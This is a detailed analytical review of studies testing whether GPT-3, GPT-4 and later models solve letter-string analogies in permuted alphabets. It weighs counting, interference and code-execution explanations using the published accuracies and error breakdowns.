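| Remove redundant letter, permuted | no loss | no loss | no loss | GPT-3 stays near its ordinary level |
| Successor, interval 1, permuted | loss if the model numbers the letters | heavy loss | loss, with answers from the ordinary alphabet | GPT-3 loses accuracy but still solves some |
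| Successor, interval 2, ordinary alphabet | loss | loss | loss, with the next letter as the answer | GPT-3 falls significantly |
| Sort, permuted | loss if the model numbers the letters | heavy loss | heavy loss | GPT-3 stays near its ordinary level at interval 2 |
| Successor and predecessor, symbols | loss if the model numbers the symbols | heavy loss | no loss | the models do worse than on permuted letters |

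GPT-3's steady results on "remove redundant letter" fit all three explanations. But dropping a repeated letter wherever it occurs is also a simple analogy, so the results rule out the broader claim that GPT-3 couldn't apply any change to a new string once the alphabet was unfamiliar.

The results for interval 2 are the best evidence that the problems require counting. GPT-3 had trouble with a two-place move even in the ordinary alphabet, and Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 did significantly worse at interval 2 than at interval 1 in the permuted one. But a model strongly biased toward writing the next letter would also fail here, so these results don't show whether the difficulty comes from counting or from interference.

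Sorting looks like evidence against all three, and especially against the idea that the model has to number its letters, since it could misnumber any of the five. But Hodel and West give GPT-3's sorting scores only in graphs, and if its accuracy was already low with the ordinary alphabet, staying near that level with a permuted one is weak evidence.

"Extend sequence" and "successor" provide a better test. At interval 1, both require finding the letter after the last one, so a failure to find it should hurt both equally. Yet in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier conference paper, the models did nearly as well as people on "extend sequence" and clearly worse on "successor". This may be because the answer to "extend sequence" is an unbroken stretch of the alphabet, which a model can copy from the prompt. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the answers to "fix sequence" and "sort"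 are also unbroken stretches at interval 1, and the models did worse than people on those.

The models did worse on symbols than on permuted letters. If interference from the familiar alphabet were the problem, symbols should be easy, because they have no familiar order to revert to. The comparison is imperfect, because Lewis and Mitchell's simplest symbol problems use only "successor" and "predecessor", while the problems with permuted letters use all six transformations. Even so, interference alone seems unlikely to explain the low scores on symbols.

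The wrong answers are informative too. Lewis and Mitchell sorted 155 of GPT-3's errors and 150 of GPT-4's into four groups. They put answers that followed the ordinary alphabet into a group for misapplied rules, together with several other kinds of mistake, such as repeating the target or adding two letters. This whole group makes up 31 per cent of GPT-3's errors and 33 per cent of GPT-4's, so visible slips back into the ordinary alphabet account for less than a third of the sample. (Their share would be somewhat higher among permuted problems alone, because the sample includes errors made with the ordinary alphabet, where such a slip can't occur.)

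A larger group of errors fits the counting explanation better. In 55 per cent of GPT-3's errors and 43 per cent of GPT-4's, the answer was related to the target but followed no rule that Lewis and Mitchell could identify. Their example is i j k q in place of i j k m. A solver that understood the change but lost its place in the alphabet would produce an answer like this, with the right shape and one wrong letter. Lewis and Mitchell don't say how many answers in this group had that shape, and the group also includes 34 per cent of people's errors.

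### Naming the next letter

A more direct approach is to ask a model about the alphabet without posing an analogy. Wu and colleagues call such side questions counterfactual comprehension checks. Lewis and Mitchell gave the models a permuted alphabet and asked "What is the next letter after a?", then asked for the letter before. They did this for every letter of every alphabet, except where the question had no answer, such as what follows the last letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with separate columns for pairs of neighbours in which at least one letter had moved from its usual place.

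| | Next: both in place | Next: one or both moved | Next: symbols | Before: both in place | Before: one or both moved | Before: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100 | 82 | 100 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

GPT-4 could evidently find a letter's neighbours in a permuted alphabet. If permuting the alphabet only added that task, and GPT-4 did it as reliably during an analogy as it did here, its accuracy on interval-1 problems should hardly have changed. Difficulty finding neighbours is a more plausible explanation for the errors of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A model that misses the next letter 18 per cent of the time, or the previous one 25 per cent, will get some analogies wrong for that reason alone.

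GPT-3 also found a neighbour more easily among symbols than among moved letters, and so did GPT-3.5 when asked for the item before, as expected if interference were a problem. The evidence is limited, because there were only two lists of ten symbols, giving 18 questions in each direction, and shorter lists are easier to search. But the analogies were harder with symbols. Interference may therefore make it harder to look up letters without being the main reason the analogies fail.

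GPT-3.5 was clearly worse at finding the previous letter than the next one, and GPT-3 did worst on the "predecessor" transformation in Hodel and West's interval-1 problems. Both results suggest that the models were looking letters up in the text rather than numbering them. Subtracting one from a position number should be about as easy as adding one, but a solver that finds a letter in the list and copies what comes after it should have more trouble going backwards.

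Hodel and West also treat those interval-1 problems as a comprehension check, which they think GPT-3 passed because it kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on most transformations. This check is much looser than Lewis and Mitchell's. The problems are themselves analogies, so a failure could come from the alphabet or from the analogy, and 30 per cent is a low threshold for concluding that the alphabet wasn't the obstacle. A model that takes one step along the list correctly 30 per cent of the time will take two steps correctly about 9 per cent of the time, so it could fall below 10 per cent at interval 2 without any failure of analogy. GPT-3 was probably better than this at single steps, judging by its 82 per cent in the table, but Hodel and West's own check doesn't rule out the possibility.

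They count GPT-3's success on "remove redundant letter" and "sort" as a further check, though only sorting uses the alphabet.

### Measuring the distance between letters

Webb and colleagues, by contrast, report from their own test, in the journal version of their reply, that GPT-4 could not reliably identify the interval between two letters in the permuted alphabet. For intervals from −2 to 2, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time. They take this as further evidence that GPT-4's difficulty is with counting.

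At first, this seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4's near-perfect scores at naming neighbours. Lewis and Mitchell used a version of the model from June 2023, while Webb and colleagues used one from January 2024 for their analogy problems. The later version is unlikely to have become worse at reading lists. The alphabets also differed, since some of Lewis and Mitchell's had only two letters moved. But their scores of 97 and 100 per cent cover only pairs with a moved letter, and nearly half of those pairs come from alphabets with twenty letters moved.

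The most likely reason is that the questions were different. A model can name the letter after "a" just by finding "a" in the prompt and copying the next letter. To give the interval between "a" and "h", it has to find both letters, work out the distance and direction between them, and express the result as a number. A model could therefore do the first task very well and still fail at the second.

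GPT-4's score of 10.8 per cent is also strangely low. Random guessing among the five whole numbers from −2 to 2 would score 20 per cent if each appeared equally often in the test, or 25 per cent if zero were left out. GPT-4 scored below both, so it must have made more systematic mistakes or given answers outside the range.

One such mistake would be to use the ordinary alphabet. In Hodel and West's alphabet, which Webb and colleagues used for their main analogy problems, 49 pairs of letters are one or two places apart. Only four of these pairs have the same interval in the ordinary alphabet: x y, o p, m o and c e. A model that ignored the new alphabet would therefore score about 8 per cent on intervals other than zero, close to GPT-4's score.

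The test shows that GPT-4 was bad at stating intervals in a strange alphabet, but not that counting was the reason. GPT-4 may have been confused about what an interval is. The letters k and w are adjacent in the permuted alphabet, so the interval between them is one, but a model that counted the letters in between would answer zero. GPT-4 may also have mixed up forwards and backwards. Webb and colleagues report the result in a single sentence of the article, without the wording of the question or a breakdown of the wrong answers, either of which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

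### One place along, or two

A newer experiment fills part of the gap between these two checks. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, a 2026 journal paper, Claire Stevenson and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, gave four models from 2024 an ordered list (the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet or a row of symbols) and asked which item came one or two places before or after a given one. The answer was a letter or symbol, as in Lewis and Mitchell's checks, and some questions involved a distance of two, as in Webb and colleagues' test.

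All four models did best when moving one place along the alphabet and worse when moving two. Stevenson and colleagues think this could explain why the models had trouble with an analogy in which a letter moves two places on. This difficulty is much like the one Webb and colleagues describe, although "counting" is a strong word for taking two steps along a list.

Difficulty finding the right place in an unfamiliar list doesn't explain all the errors that Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o made on the analogies. Claude 3.5 answered the list questions about equally well for all three lists, but its accuracy on analogies fell from 68 per cent with the ordinary alphabet to 46 per cent with symbols. GPT-4o did well on the list questions for both the ordinary and the Greek alphabet, but worse on Greek analogies than on ordinary ones. The test was small, with five questions for each combination of distance and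 direction.

Stevenson and colleagues also reduced the analogies to their simplest form, in which a model saw one letter change and had to change another in the same way. For example, if c changes to e, then h changes to j, the letter two places after it. Anyone who can find the letter two places after h can do the final step, but the analogy also requires the solver to work out that the change is a move of two places.

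The models could solve all of these problems with the ordinary alphabet. When it was replaced with symbols, they could still repeat an item when the example called for it, but all of them, including Claude 3.5, had trouble moving forward two places or moving back any number of places. Claude 3.5 had handled the list questions about as well with symbols as with letters, so its extra difficulty seems to arise when it has to work out the relation from an example.

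The children in the same study, who were between seven and nine years old, also had trouble with two of these rules. They got 52 per cent right on the problem with a two-place move and 38 per cent on a problem that combined a backward move with doubled letters, while GPT-4o got 45 and 39 per cent. The children's difficulty supports the general idea of an auxiliary demand. But they did about equally well with all three alphabets, whereas the models did even worse when the alphabet was unfamiliar.

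### Whether finding the relation is a side task

Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the permuted problems require indexing. They argue that a solver can complete the problem with b f z t by understanding what "successor" and "predecessor" mean in the alphabet provided, without working out that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They designed the variants to test this understanding. They add that counting goes against the spirit of the domain, from which Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded arithmetic.

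They are right that position numbers aren't logically necessary, as the table of transformations also shows. Their appeal to the spirit of the domain is less persuasive, because what Hofstadter and Mitchell intended when they designed the puzzles doesn't determine how a language model solves them. If a model can only use an unfamiliar alphabet by numbering its letters, the problems require counting for that model, even though they don't for a person. GPT-4's behaviour offers some support for this, because it converted letters into numbers when it could run code. But programs commonly handle lists by looking up an item's position, so this is little evidence of how GPT-4 solves the problems without code.

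The defenders have a better reply that drops the emphasis on counting. A comprehension check requires one lookup and names the relation in words. An analogy requires the solver to find the letter that changed, identify the relation, find the matching letter in the target, look up its neighbour and write everything out in order. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer, and Lewis and Mitchell cut off each response at the first closing bracket. A model might manage each step separately and still fail to do them all in a row with nowhere to write down the results. Unlike the claim about counting, this reply fits GPT-4's perfect scores on the next-letter check. It also implies that a model should improve when it can write out its reasoning, even without running code.

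Some of the steps on that list are arguably part of the analogy itself. Webb and colleagues treat counting as something a model has to do "to generate the inputs to analogical reasoning", so for them the reasoning begins once the relations are known. Hofstadter saw deciding how to interpret the change as part of the puzzle, so by his standard a solver that can't recognize the change from t to n as a move to the next letter of the permuted alphabet has failed at the main task.

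For the dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4, the wording of the original claim matters more than either theory. In 2023, Webb and colleagues credited GPT-3 with a very general capacity "to identify and generalize" relational patterns. Most of that claim would still hold if a model identified the rule but lost track of its position while applying it, but not if the model couldn't identify a shift of one or two places in an alphabet printed in the prompt, because identifying the pattern is half of the claim.

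## Letting the model run code or reason at length

If GPT-4 does badly with a permuted alphabet only because it counts badly, it should do well when a program does the counting. Webb and colleagues tested this with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write a program, run it and read the result before answering. The problems used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet at intervals 1 and 2, with no generalizations.

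With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people Webb and colleagues recruited through Prolific. The first version of their paper, from 2024, tested GPT-4 only with code and without it. For the 2025 journal version, they added two conditions. In one, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning but ran no code. In the other, it had access to the code tool but was told not to use it.

| Condition | Accuracy |
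|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 21.7% |
| GPT-4 with the code facility, instructed not to use it | 22.5% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | about 34% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 with code | about 61% (estimate) |
| People | about 61% (estimate) |

The article states the first two percentages and shows the others in a graph. The estimates here were calculated from its P values. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Webb and colleagues report P = 0.92 for code against people, 0.004 for chain of thought against GPT-4 alone, 0.000044 for code against chain of thought, and 0.00000003 for people against chain of thought. If each comparison was a simple logistic regression, and the code and chain-of-thought conditions had 120 problems each, all four values fit 41 correct answers with chain of thought, 73 with code and a human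 average of about 61 per cent.

A P value of 0.92 means that the experiment gave no sign of a difference between GPT-4 with code and people, but it doesn't show that they are equal. With 120 problems, the margin of error on the code score is about nine percentage points either way. The human standard was also fairly low, since the participants missed about two problems in five. A better-prepared group might have done better than GPT-4.

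### One problem from start to finish

Webb and colleagues published GPT-4's full response to one problem, which makes it possible to separate what the model did from what its program did. The alphabet, in groups of five, is:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

The source is q a h v → q a h m, and the target is k w b f. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so this is a successor problem with an interval of 2. Python numbers list items from zero, so x has index 0 and q has index 12.

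| Step | The model | The program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plans to find the relation in the source and apply it to the target | |
| 2 | writes code to look up the source letters | finds q a h v at 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m at 12, 13, 14, 17 |
| 3 | notices that the first three numbers stay the same and the last goes from 15 to 17 | |
| 4 | decides to keep the first three target letters and move the last one two places on | |
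| 5 | writes code that carries out this rule | finds k w b f at 3, 4, 5, 6, adds 2 to the 6, looks up letter 8, which is t, and joins it to k w b |
| 6 | gives the answer k w b t | |

In the article, Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 "only relied on code execution to convert letters into their corresponding indices". In this example, the program also added two to the index, turned the result back into a letter and assembled the answer, as they acknowledge in their commentary on the response. But GPT-4 worked out the rule in ordinary prose, between the two pieces of code.

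The code helped GPT-4 find the rule as well as apply it, because the numbers made the rule easier to spot. To see how far apart v and m are in the permuted alphabet, a solver has to find both letters and notice the g between them, whereas the difference between 15 and 17 is obvious.

The code also makes the explanation more trustworthy. A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes out first. Here, a program containing the stated rule as a line of arithmetic produced the answer, so GPT-4 must have had a rule that worked for this problem. It also made the alphabet circular in case a move ran past the last letter, though the problem didn't require this. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4's correct answers always came with an accurate explanation of the rule, so they were unlikely to be lucky guesses.

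### What each control rules out

Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 with code execution through a different OpenAI service from the one they used to test it without. The service with code execution might have added hidden instructions to the prompt that improved the answers whether or not any code ran. But when GPT-4 was told not to use code in that service, it scored 22.5 per cent, against 21.7 per cent in the ordinary service, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.73). Webb and colleagues therefore conclude that running code caused the improvement.

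However, this control may have removed written reasoning as well as code. When GPT-4 could run programs, it usually wrote out its reasoning too, and written reasoning alone improved its score. The control condition scored no better than GPT-4 giving only an answer, which suggests that GPT-4 wrote little or no reasoning in the control. If so, the rise from 22.5 per cent to about 61 per cent combines the effects of code and written reasoning, and the still large rise from about 34 to about 61 per cent is a better measure of what code contributes.

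Another worry is that GPT-4 had already seen the problems. Its training data ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had put their problem set online. Webb and colleagues therefore wrote new problems in a second shuffled alphabet:

nhvbo pyztm rwxfi qdjlc askge u

The only consecutive pairs this alphabet shares with the ordinary one are o p, y z and w x. GPT-4 with code did about equally well with the old and new alphabets (P = 0.52), so it wasn't relying on remembered answers to Hodel and West's problems.

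They also tested an older version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023, before those problems appeared. Without code, it did about as well as the newer version (P = 0.12), which shows that exposure to the problem set gave the newer model little or no help when it had to answer directly. They didn't run this comparison with code, so it is much weaker evidence about the successes with code, for which the second alphabet is the relevant check. Memorization was never very likely to explain those successes anyway, because a model that remembered the answers should have been able to give them without running a program.

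None of these controls changes the type of problem. A model can't solve problems in the second alphabet by recalling particular memorized strings, but the alphabet is still a list of 26 letters in the prompt, and a program can handle any such list the same way.

### Other differences between the conditions

In the 2024 version of the experiment, the availability of code was only one of several differences between the two conditions.

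| | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 600 | 120 |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Opening of the task | "Let's try to complete the pattern" | "Let's solve a puzzle problem" |
| Form of the answer | only the answer, with no explanation | free, usually with long reasoning |
| Scoring | short answers in a regular format | Webb and colleagues read each response and scored it by hand |
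| Refusals | | Webb and colleagues generated a new response until GPT-4 gave an answer |

The smaller sample makes the code score less precise but doesn't favour either condition. The higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, which probably didn't help on problems with one intended answer and may have hurt a little.

Rerunning the problems that GPT-4 refused to answer could have raised its score. GPT-4 sometimes declined on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain, and a rerun gave it another chance at what was presumably a hard problem. Webb and colleagues counted its first answer as final, even if that answer was hedged. The size of any increase depends on how often GPT-4 refused. Counting every refusal as an error would have been harsh, since people in the experiment had to write something for each problem, but reporting the score both ways would have shown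 how much the reruns mattered.

Hand scoring leaves some room for judgement when a long response contains several candidate answers. The risk is limited here because each problem has one intended string, and Webb and colleagues published the complete responses.

The most serious difference between the two conditions is the form of the answer. GPT-4 alone had to answer immediately, while GPT-4 with code could plan, check intermediate results and explain its answer. From the 2024 results alone, a critic could reasonably have attributed the better performance to the extra writing rather than to the code. The chain-of-thought condition in the journal version answers most of this objection.

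### Reasoning without code

Writing out a chain of thought improved GPT-4's accuracy on permuted alphabets, but GPT-4 was still far less accurate than people. This suggests that its trouble didn't come only from having to do every step at once.

Webb and colleagues interpret this as further support for the counting explanation, since written reasoning helps models with exact numerical tasks but is less reliable than a program. Their separate test, in which GPT-4 rarely gave the correct interval between two letters, also supports that explanation. The result with written reasoning could also reflect a broader difficulty in using an unfamiliar order, because a model can write at length and still reason from the ordinary alphabet. The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had misnumbered a letter would leave the wrong number in its reasoning, while one that had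 reverted to the ordinary alphabet might write "the letter after a is b".

Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out chain of thought and models trained to reason at length. They wanted to test the published claim, which was about simple prompts, and they agree with the original paper that simple zero-shot prompts are the most appropriate way to measure a model's ability to reason by analogy. That choice is reasonable for checking the 2023 result but less convincing as a general standard, because a zero-shot test can still let the model reason before answering. Requiring a model to begin its answer at once imposes a restriction that the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment didn't have, since they were given up to ten minutes for six problems.

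Preventing a model from running code or reasoning at length is appropriate for testing claims about what the network can do in a single pass, before it has written anything. Lewis and Mitchell's results are good evidence about that for the models they tested.

### Where code helped and where it didn't

GPT-4's results with code vary widely between transformations, which the overall score doesn't show. The 2024 version lists how many errors GPT-4 made with code on each kind of problem, out of ten problems at each interval.

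| Transformation | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove redundant letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

This makes 70 correct answers out of 120, or 58 per cent. The journal version probably uses slightly different counts. The share of errors that followed an alternative rule fell from 46 per cent in the first version to 38 per cent in the journal version, whose P values fit 73 correct answers better than 70. The P value for the comparison with people also rose from 0.496 to 0.92, although a change in the statistical model could explain some of that. A difference of three answers wouldn't alter the broad pattern, but individual cells in the table could have changed.

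The comparison between intervals best supports the counting explanation. Both people and GPT-4 without code did significantly worse when letters were two places apart (interval 2) instead of one (interval 1). When GPT-4 used a program to measure the distance, it solved ten fewer problems at interval 2 than at interval 1, and "extend sequence" accounted for nine of those ten. The larger interval made almost no difference on the other five transformations together, where GPT-4 solved 30 of 50 problems at interval 1 and 29 of 50 at interval 2.

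The exception was the "extend sequence" problem at interval 2, in which x y l k becomes x y l k b. GPT-4 measured the step in the source on the one problem it got right. On the other nine, it ran no code to measure the step and continued the target as if the step were one. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence that counting limits GPT-4's performance. But GPT-4 had a tool that could count and didn't use it for those nine. Its errors seem to come more from a habit of adding the next letter than from a failure to count.

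"Fix sequence" and "sort" are harder to reconcile with a pure counting explanation. GPT-4 solved none of the 20 problems that required fixing a sequence and 6 of the 20 that required sorting, even though it could look up every position exactly. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that translating letters into numbers isn't as useful for these two transformations. Yet one of the sorting problems becomes very easy in numbers. Its source, x k l y w → x y l k w, becomes:

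0 3 2 1 4 → 0 1 2 3 4

The target h r q a j becomes 14 11 12 13 10. Sorting those numbers, which a program could do in one line, gives 10 11 12 13 14, or j r q a h. A stray letter in a "fix sequence" problem would be just as easy to spot, because its number would interrupt a regular run.

The remaining difficulty must therefore lie partly in choosing a rule. In the same problem, the source also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", and many of GPT-4's errors on these two transformations followed a valid alternative rule like this one. A solver can't tell from exact positions which of two fitting rules the designers intended. But some errors, including 8 of the 14 on sorting problems, fit no such rule, so neither bad counting nor a valid alternative rule explains all of them.

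Webb and colleagues say that, apart from "extend sequence" at interval 2, the pattern across transformations matched the human one reasonably well, though they note that ten problems per cell is a small sample. This suggests that people also found fixing and sorting relatively hard. GPT-4's failures on those problems don't put it below the human standard, but they do limit what we can conclude about the benefit of code. Code removed most of the difficulty from problems that depend on moving a known distance along the alphabet, but helped much less when the solver has to work out what kind of disorder is being corrected in the source.

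### Turning letters into numbers

Lewis and Mitchell's deeper objection to the experiment concerns how GPT-4 succeeded. It converted the letters into positions, so q a h v → q a h m became 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17. The target became 3 4 5 6, and the answer 3 4 5 8. Number patterns like this are common in schoolbooks, puzzles and programming exercises, so Lewis and Mitchell find it unsurprising that GPT-4 did well where "familiar" numerical patterns were useful. They think the conversion lets GPT-4 solve the problems without the general idea of a successor, which they meant to test.

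Webb and colleagues accept that GPT-4 turned the problems into a familiar format, but they think it deserves credit for doing so. Psychologists call such a change re-representation. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century emphasized that people solve insight problems by finding a new way to describe them. Research on analogy has a similar theme, and Webb and colleagues say the basic role of analogy in problem solving is to make sense of an unfamiliar problem by mapping it onto a familiar one. They add that GPT-4, given a strange alphabet and a puzzle, converted the problem to numbers without being told to.

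*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey that connects research on language models with theories from cognitive science, counts re-representation among the processes involved in analogy. It interprets language models' trouble with new alphabets as a problem with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation.

This support also creates a problem for Webb and colleagues. If re-representing the letters as positions is part of reasoning by analogy, then GPT-4 without code was failing at part of the ability under test, and its score of 21.7 per cent can't be blamed entirely on a side task. If it is only a side task, then doing it well isn't evidence of analogical skill. The most plausible way to hold both views is to split the conversion into two steps. Deciding to treat the letters as positions, which GPT-4 did itself, could be part of the analogy, while finding that v is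 number 15, which the program did, is clerical work.

But converting the letters into positions may not have taken much insight. Programs routinely look up positions, and GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of code, so it might have done the same for almost any question about an ordered list, without connecting this puzzle to a number pattern. That habit is sensible, but it differs from the insight that the Gestalt psychologists described. GPT-4 also didn't always measure an interval when the problem called for it, as its nine failures on "extend sequence" show.

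The experiment makes the simplest version of the critics' theory hard to maintain. If GPT-4 could only reproduce answers to similar problems, it shouldn't have been able to solve puzzles in two invented alphabets by any method. Webb and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the presence of the problems in the training data could not explain this success. In the article they say, more cautiously, that it is "difficult to explain" in that way. A more careful version of the theory is still possible, in which GPT-4 needs to reach a familiar format before it can find the relation, and then finds it because it has seen many similar number patterns. Webb and colleagues would answer, correctly, that people also depend on familiar cases, but people in these experiments could work with the letters directly.

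To separate the conversion from the rest of the problem, researchers could give GPT-4 the numbers directly, with no code and no alphabet, and ask it to complete 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17 with 3 4 5 6. If it did about as well as it had with code, the conversion would account for nearly all of the improvement. A harder test would describe an order in a form that doesn't reduce to a list, such as a set of statements about which symbol comes before which. A solver could still represent the problem differently, but it would have to find a suitable format rather than apply a standard command.

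Webb and colleagues also warn against concluding that models always need code for counterfactual analogies. They point out that GPT-3, without any tool, solved problems from 2023 in which a change in a letter string carries over to words such as "cold cool warm". This is evidence of transfer from letters to words, but it doesn't address the critics' point very well. The alphabet and the scale from cold to hot are both in their usual order, so the solver never has to use an order it has just been given.

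### The model and its tool

Even if GPT-4 and a program together can solve these analogies, it isn't obvious that GPT-4 alone can. Webb and colleagues attribute the success to "the system as a whole", but their article's title credits "large language models" with the ability.

The published response supports them up to a point. GPT-4 compared the two source strings, left three letters alone and selected the last letter of the target to change. The tool only ran the code GPT-4 gave it, which added two, and couldn't determine which feature of a string mattered. When GPT-4 chose the wrong rule, the tool didn't correct it. The very low score on "fix sequence" shows how little the tool could do by itself.

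A person who solves a long multiplication with pencil and paper still understands multiplication, and the same could be true of a model that runs a program. The comparison is weaker if the tool supplies something the person would otherwise have to understand. Here the program's numbers made it easy to see that m lies two places after v, which is part of what the solver is supposed to notice.

Which description is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict how an assistant will handle an unfamiliar ordering should test it with the tools it will have in use, and for that purpose the 2025 result is more relevant than the critics' scores. But the theoretical claim from 2023 was about a capacity that emerges in a network from learning to predict text, so a success that depends on an external program supports it only for the part of the work the network did. Webb and colleagues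 acknowledge that people don't need to write code to count items in a list, so the result also doesn't establish that GPT-4 and people solve these problems in the same way.

### Later reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained many models, usually called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models are the natural candidates for a new test because they could list the permuted alphabet with a number beside each letter and then do in prose what GPT-4's program did in Python. They could also check each step, which GPT-4 seldom did well in 2024.

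As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 reasoning model on letter-string analogies in a permuted alphabet without tools. Such a test may exist outside the literature on this dispute, but the papers that discuss the problem still rely on results from old models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) cites studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as evidence that language models weren't robust to changes that didn't affect people. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) draws on Lewis and Mitchell's study to say, in the present tense, that language models do significantly worse with even small variations such as permuted alphabets. That study is sound evidence about three GPT models from 2023 or earlier, but it can't support a claim about language models in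 general three years later.

The newest experiments on letter strings leave the same gap. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* tested models from 2024, and its unfamiliar alphabets were Greek letters and symbols. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used small open models, including Qwen 3-4B, on changes such as a b c → a b d, with the alphabet in its usual order. Given two solved examples, the models could mostly replace the last letter with its successor, but they had more trouble replacing the first letter with its predecessor. One Gemma model got the new first letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged third letter correctly. These models had to answer immediately, so their results don't show what a large model could do after reasoning at length.

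The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from a different kind of analogy problem, Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of figures. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on written versions of these matrices. They then made the matrices longer, widened the range of values and added simulated uncertainty about what the figures looked like.

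| | Original matrices | Harder matrices |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |

Although o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning on the harder problems, it scored close to chance. More reasoning didn't guarantee that these two models could apply a skill to a changed version of a test. But Camposampiero and colleagues changed several things at once, and added uncertainty makes a problem harder in a way that reordering an alphabet may not. Their result is a reason to test reasoning models on permuted alphabets rather than assume they will succeed, but it doesn't predict the outcome, especially for models released since early 2025.

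ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. Scores reported by ARC Prize, which runs the test, rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. The best current models are therefore unlikely to have a general inability to infer new rules. The scores don't settle whether models can reason by analogy with a permuted alphabet, though, because the grid puzzles don't require replacing a thoroughly learned order with a new one.

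A current reasoning model would probably do well on the simple permuted problems because they require few steps. A useful experiment would test the model without tools on matched problems in the ordinary and permuted alphabets, at both intervals, and publish its reasoning along with its answers. Equal accuracy on the two alphabets would remove the objection that the ability belongs to an external program. Lewis and Mitchell's other objection would remain if the reasoning showed the model numbering all 26 letters before working on the puzzle.

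## How answers are scored and compared with people's

In all these experiments, "accuracy" means agreement with the rule the problem's designers had in mind. Mitchell objected to the word in January 2023 because it suggests each problem has only one correct answer. Hodel and West accept her objection but use the word anyway, to keep their results comparable with the original ones. Lewis and Mitchell also keep the original scoring. They note that people generally agree on the best answer, and that those who disagree tend to differ in a few particular ways.

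This convention matters little for simple successor problems but a lot for "sort" problems. In the permuted problem x k l y w → x y l k w, with the target h r q a j, sorting the letters gives j r q a h, while swapping the second and fourth letters gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues call the swap valid but less abstract, and they mark it wrong.

The rules give different answers here because Webb and colleagues chose the positions separately for source and target. In this target, the first and fifth letters are out of place. If the second and fourth had been out of place instead, the target would have been j a q r h, and both rules would have given j r q a h. Five letters form ten pairs, so if each pair is equally likely, a solver who swaps by position will be marked right about one time in ten.

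A permuted alphabet may also make solvers more likely to choose the swap. Anyone who knows the alphabet can see that a d c b e → a b c d e puts the letters in order. Seeing this in x k l y w → x y l k w requires checking the permuted alphabet, while the exchange of k and y is obvious without it. Some of the models' lost accuracy on "sort" could therefore come from swapping letters instead of sorting them. But the swap is just as obvious to people, and their accuracy on permuted problems did not fall much.

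A second source pair would remove the ambiguity. For example, x y l w k → x y l k w swaps the fourth and fifth letters, so no single swap explains both pairs. But the problem would then test learning from two examples, which is easier than the original task.

### The kinds of wrong answer

Lewis and Mitchell randomly picked five of each model's wrong answers from each combination of transformation and alphabet, or fewer where the model had made fewer than five mistakes. They also took 184 wrong answers from people, and sorted all the answers by hand into the same four groups. The examples in the table are all answers to the problem a b c d → a b c e with the target i j k l.

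| Kind of error | Example | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an alternative rule | i j k e | 38.6% | 22.0% | 5.8% |
| Applies a rule that doesn't fit the source | i j k l m | 14.7% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| Related to the target, but follows no clear rule | i j k q | 34.2% | 42.7% | 55.5% |
| Unrelated to the target | z y x b | 12.5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

Many of the alternative rules are literal descriptions of the source. Lewis and Mitchell give these examples from people's answers:

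| Source | Literal rule | Target | Intended answer | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f g h i → f g h j | replace the last letter with j | e f g h | e f g i | e f g j |
| g g h i j k → g h i j k | remove the first letter | k l m n n o | k l m n o | l m n n o |
| b f g h i → e f g h i | replace the first letter with e | h i r k l | h i j k l | e i r k l |
| b c f e d → b c d e f | swap the third and fifth letters | v t u s w | s t u v w | v t w s u |

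GPT-4 gave literal answers of the same kind. GPT-3 gave only a few, nearly all on "remove redundant letter". People also found a rule for "fix sequence" that neither model used. They counted how many places the changed letter had moved along the alphabet, then moved the corresponding letter of the target by the same number. In the third example above, b moves three places to become e, so moving h three places would give k i r k l. Someone who answers this way has missed the broken sequence but is still looking for a relation between letters, which the literal rule ignores.

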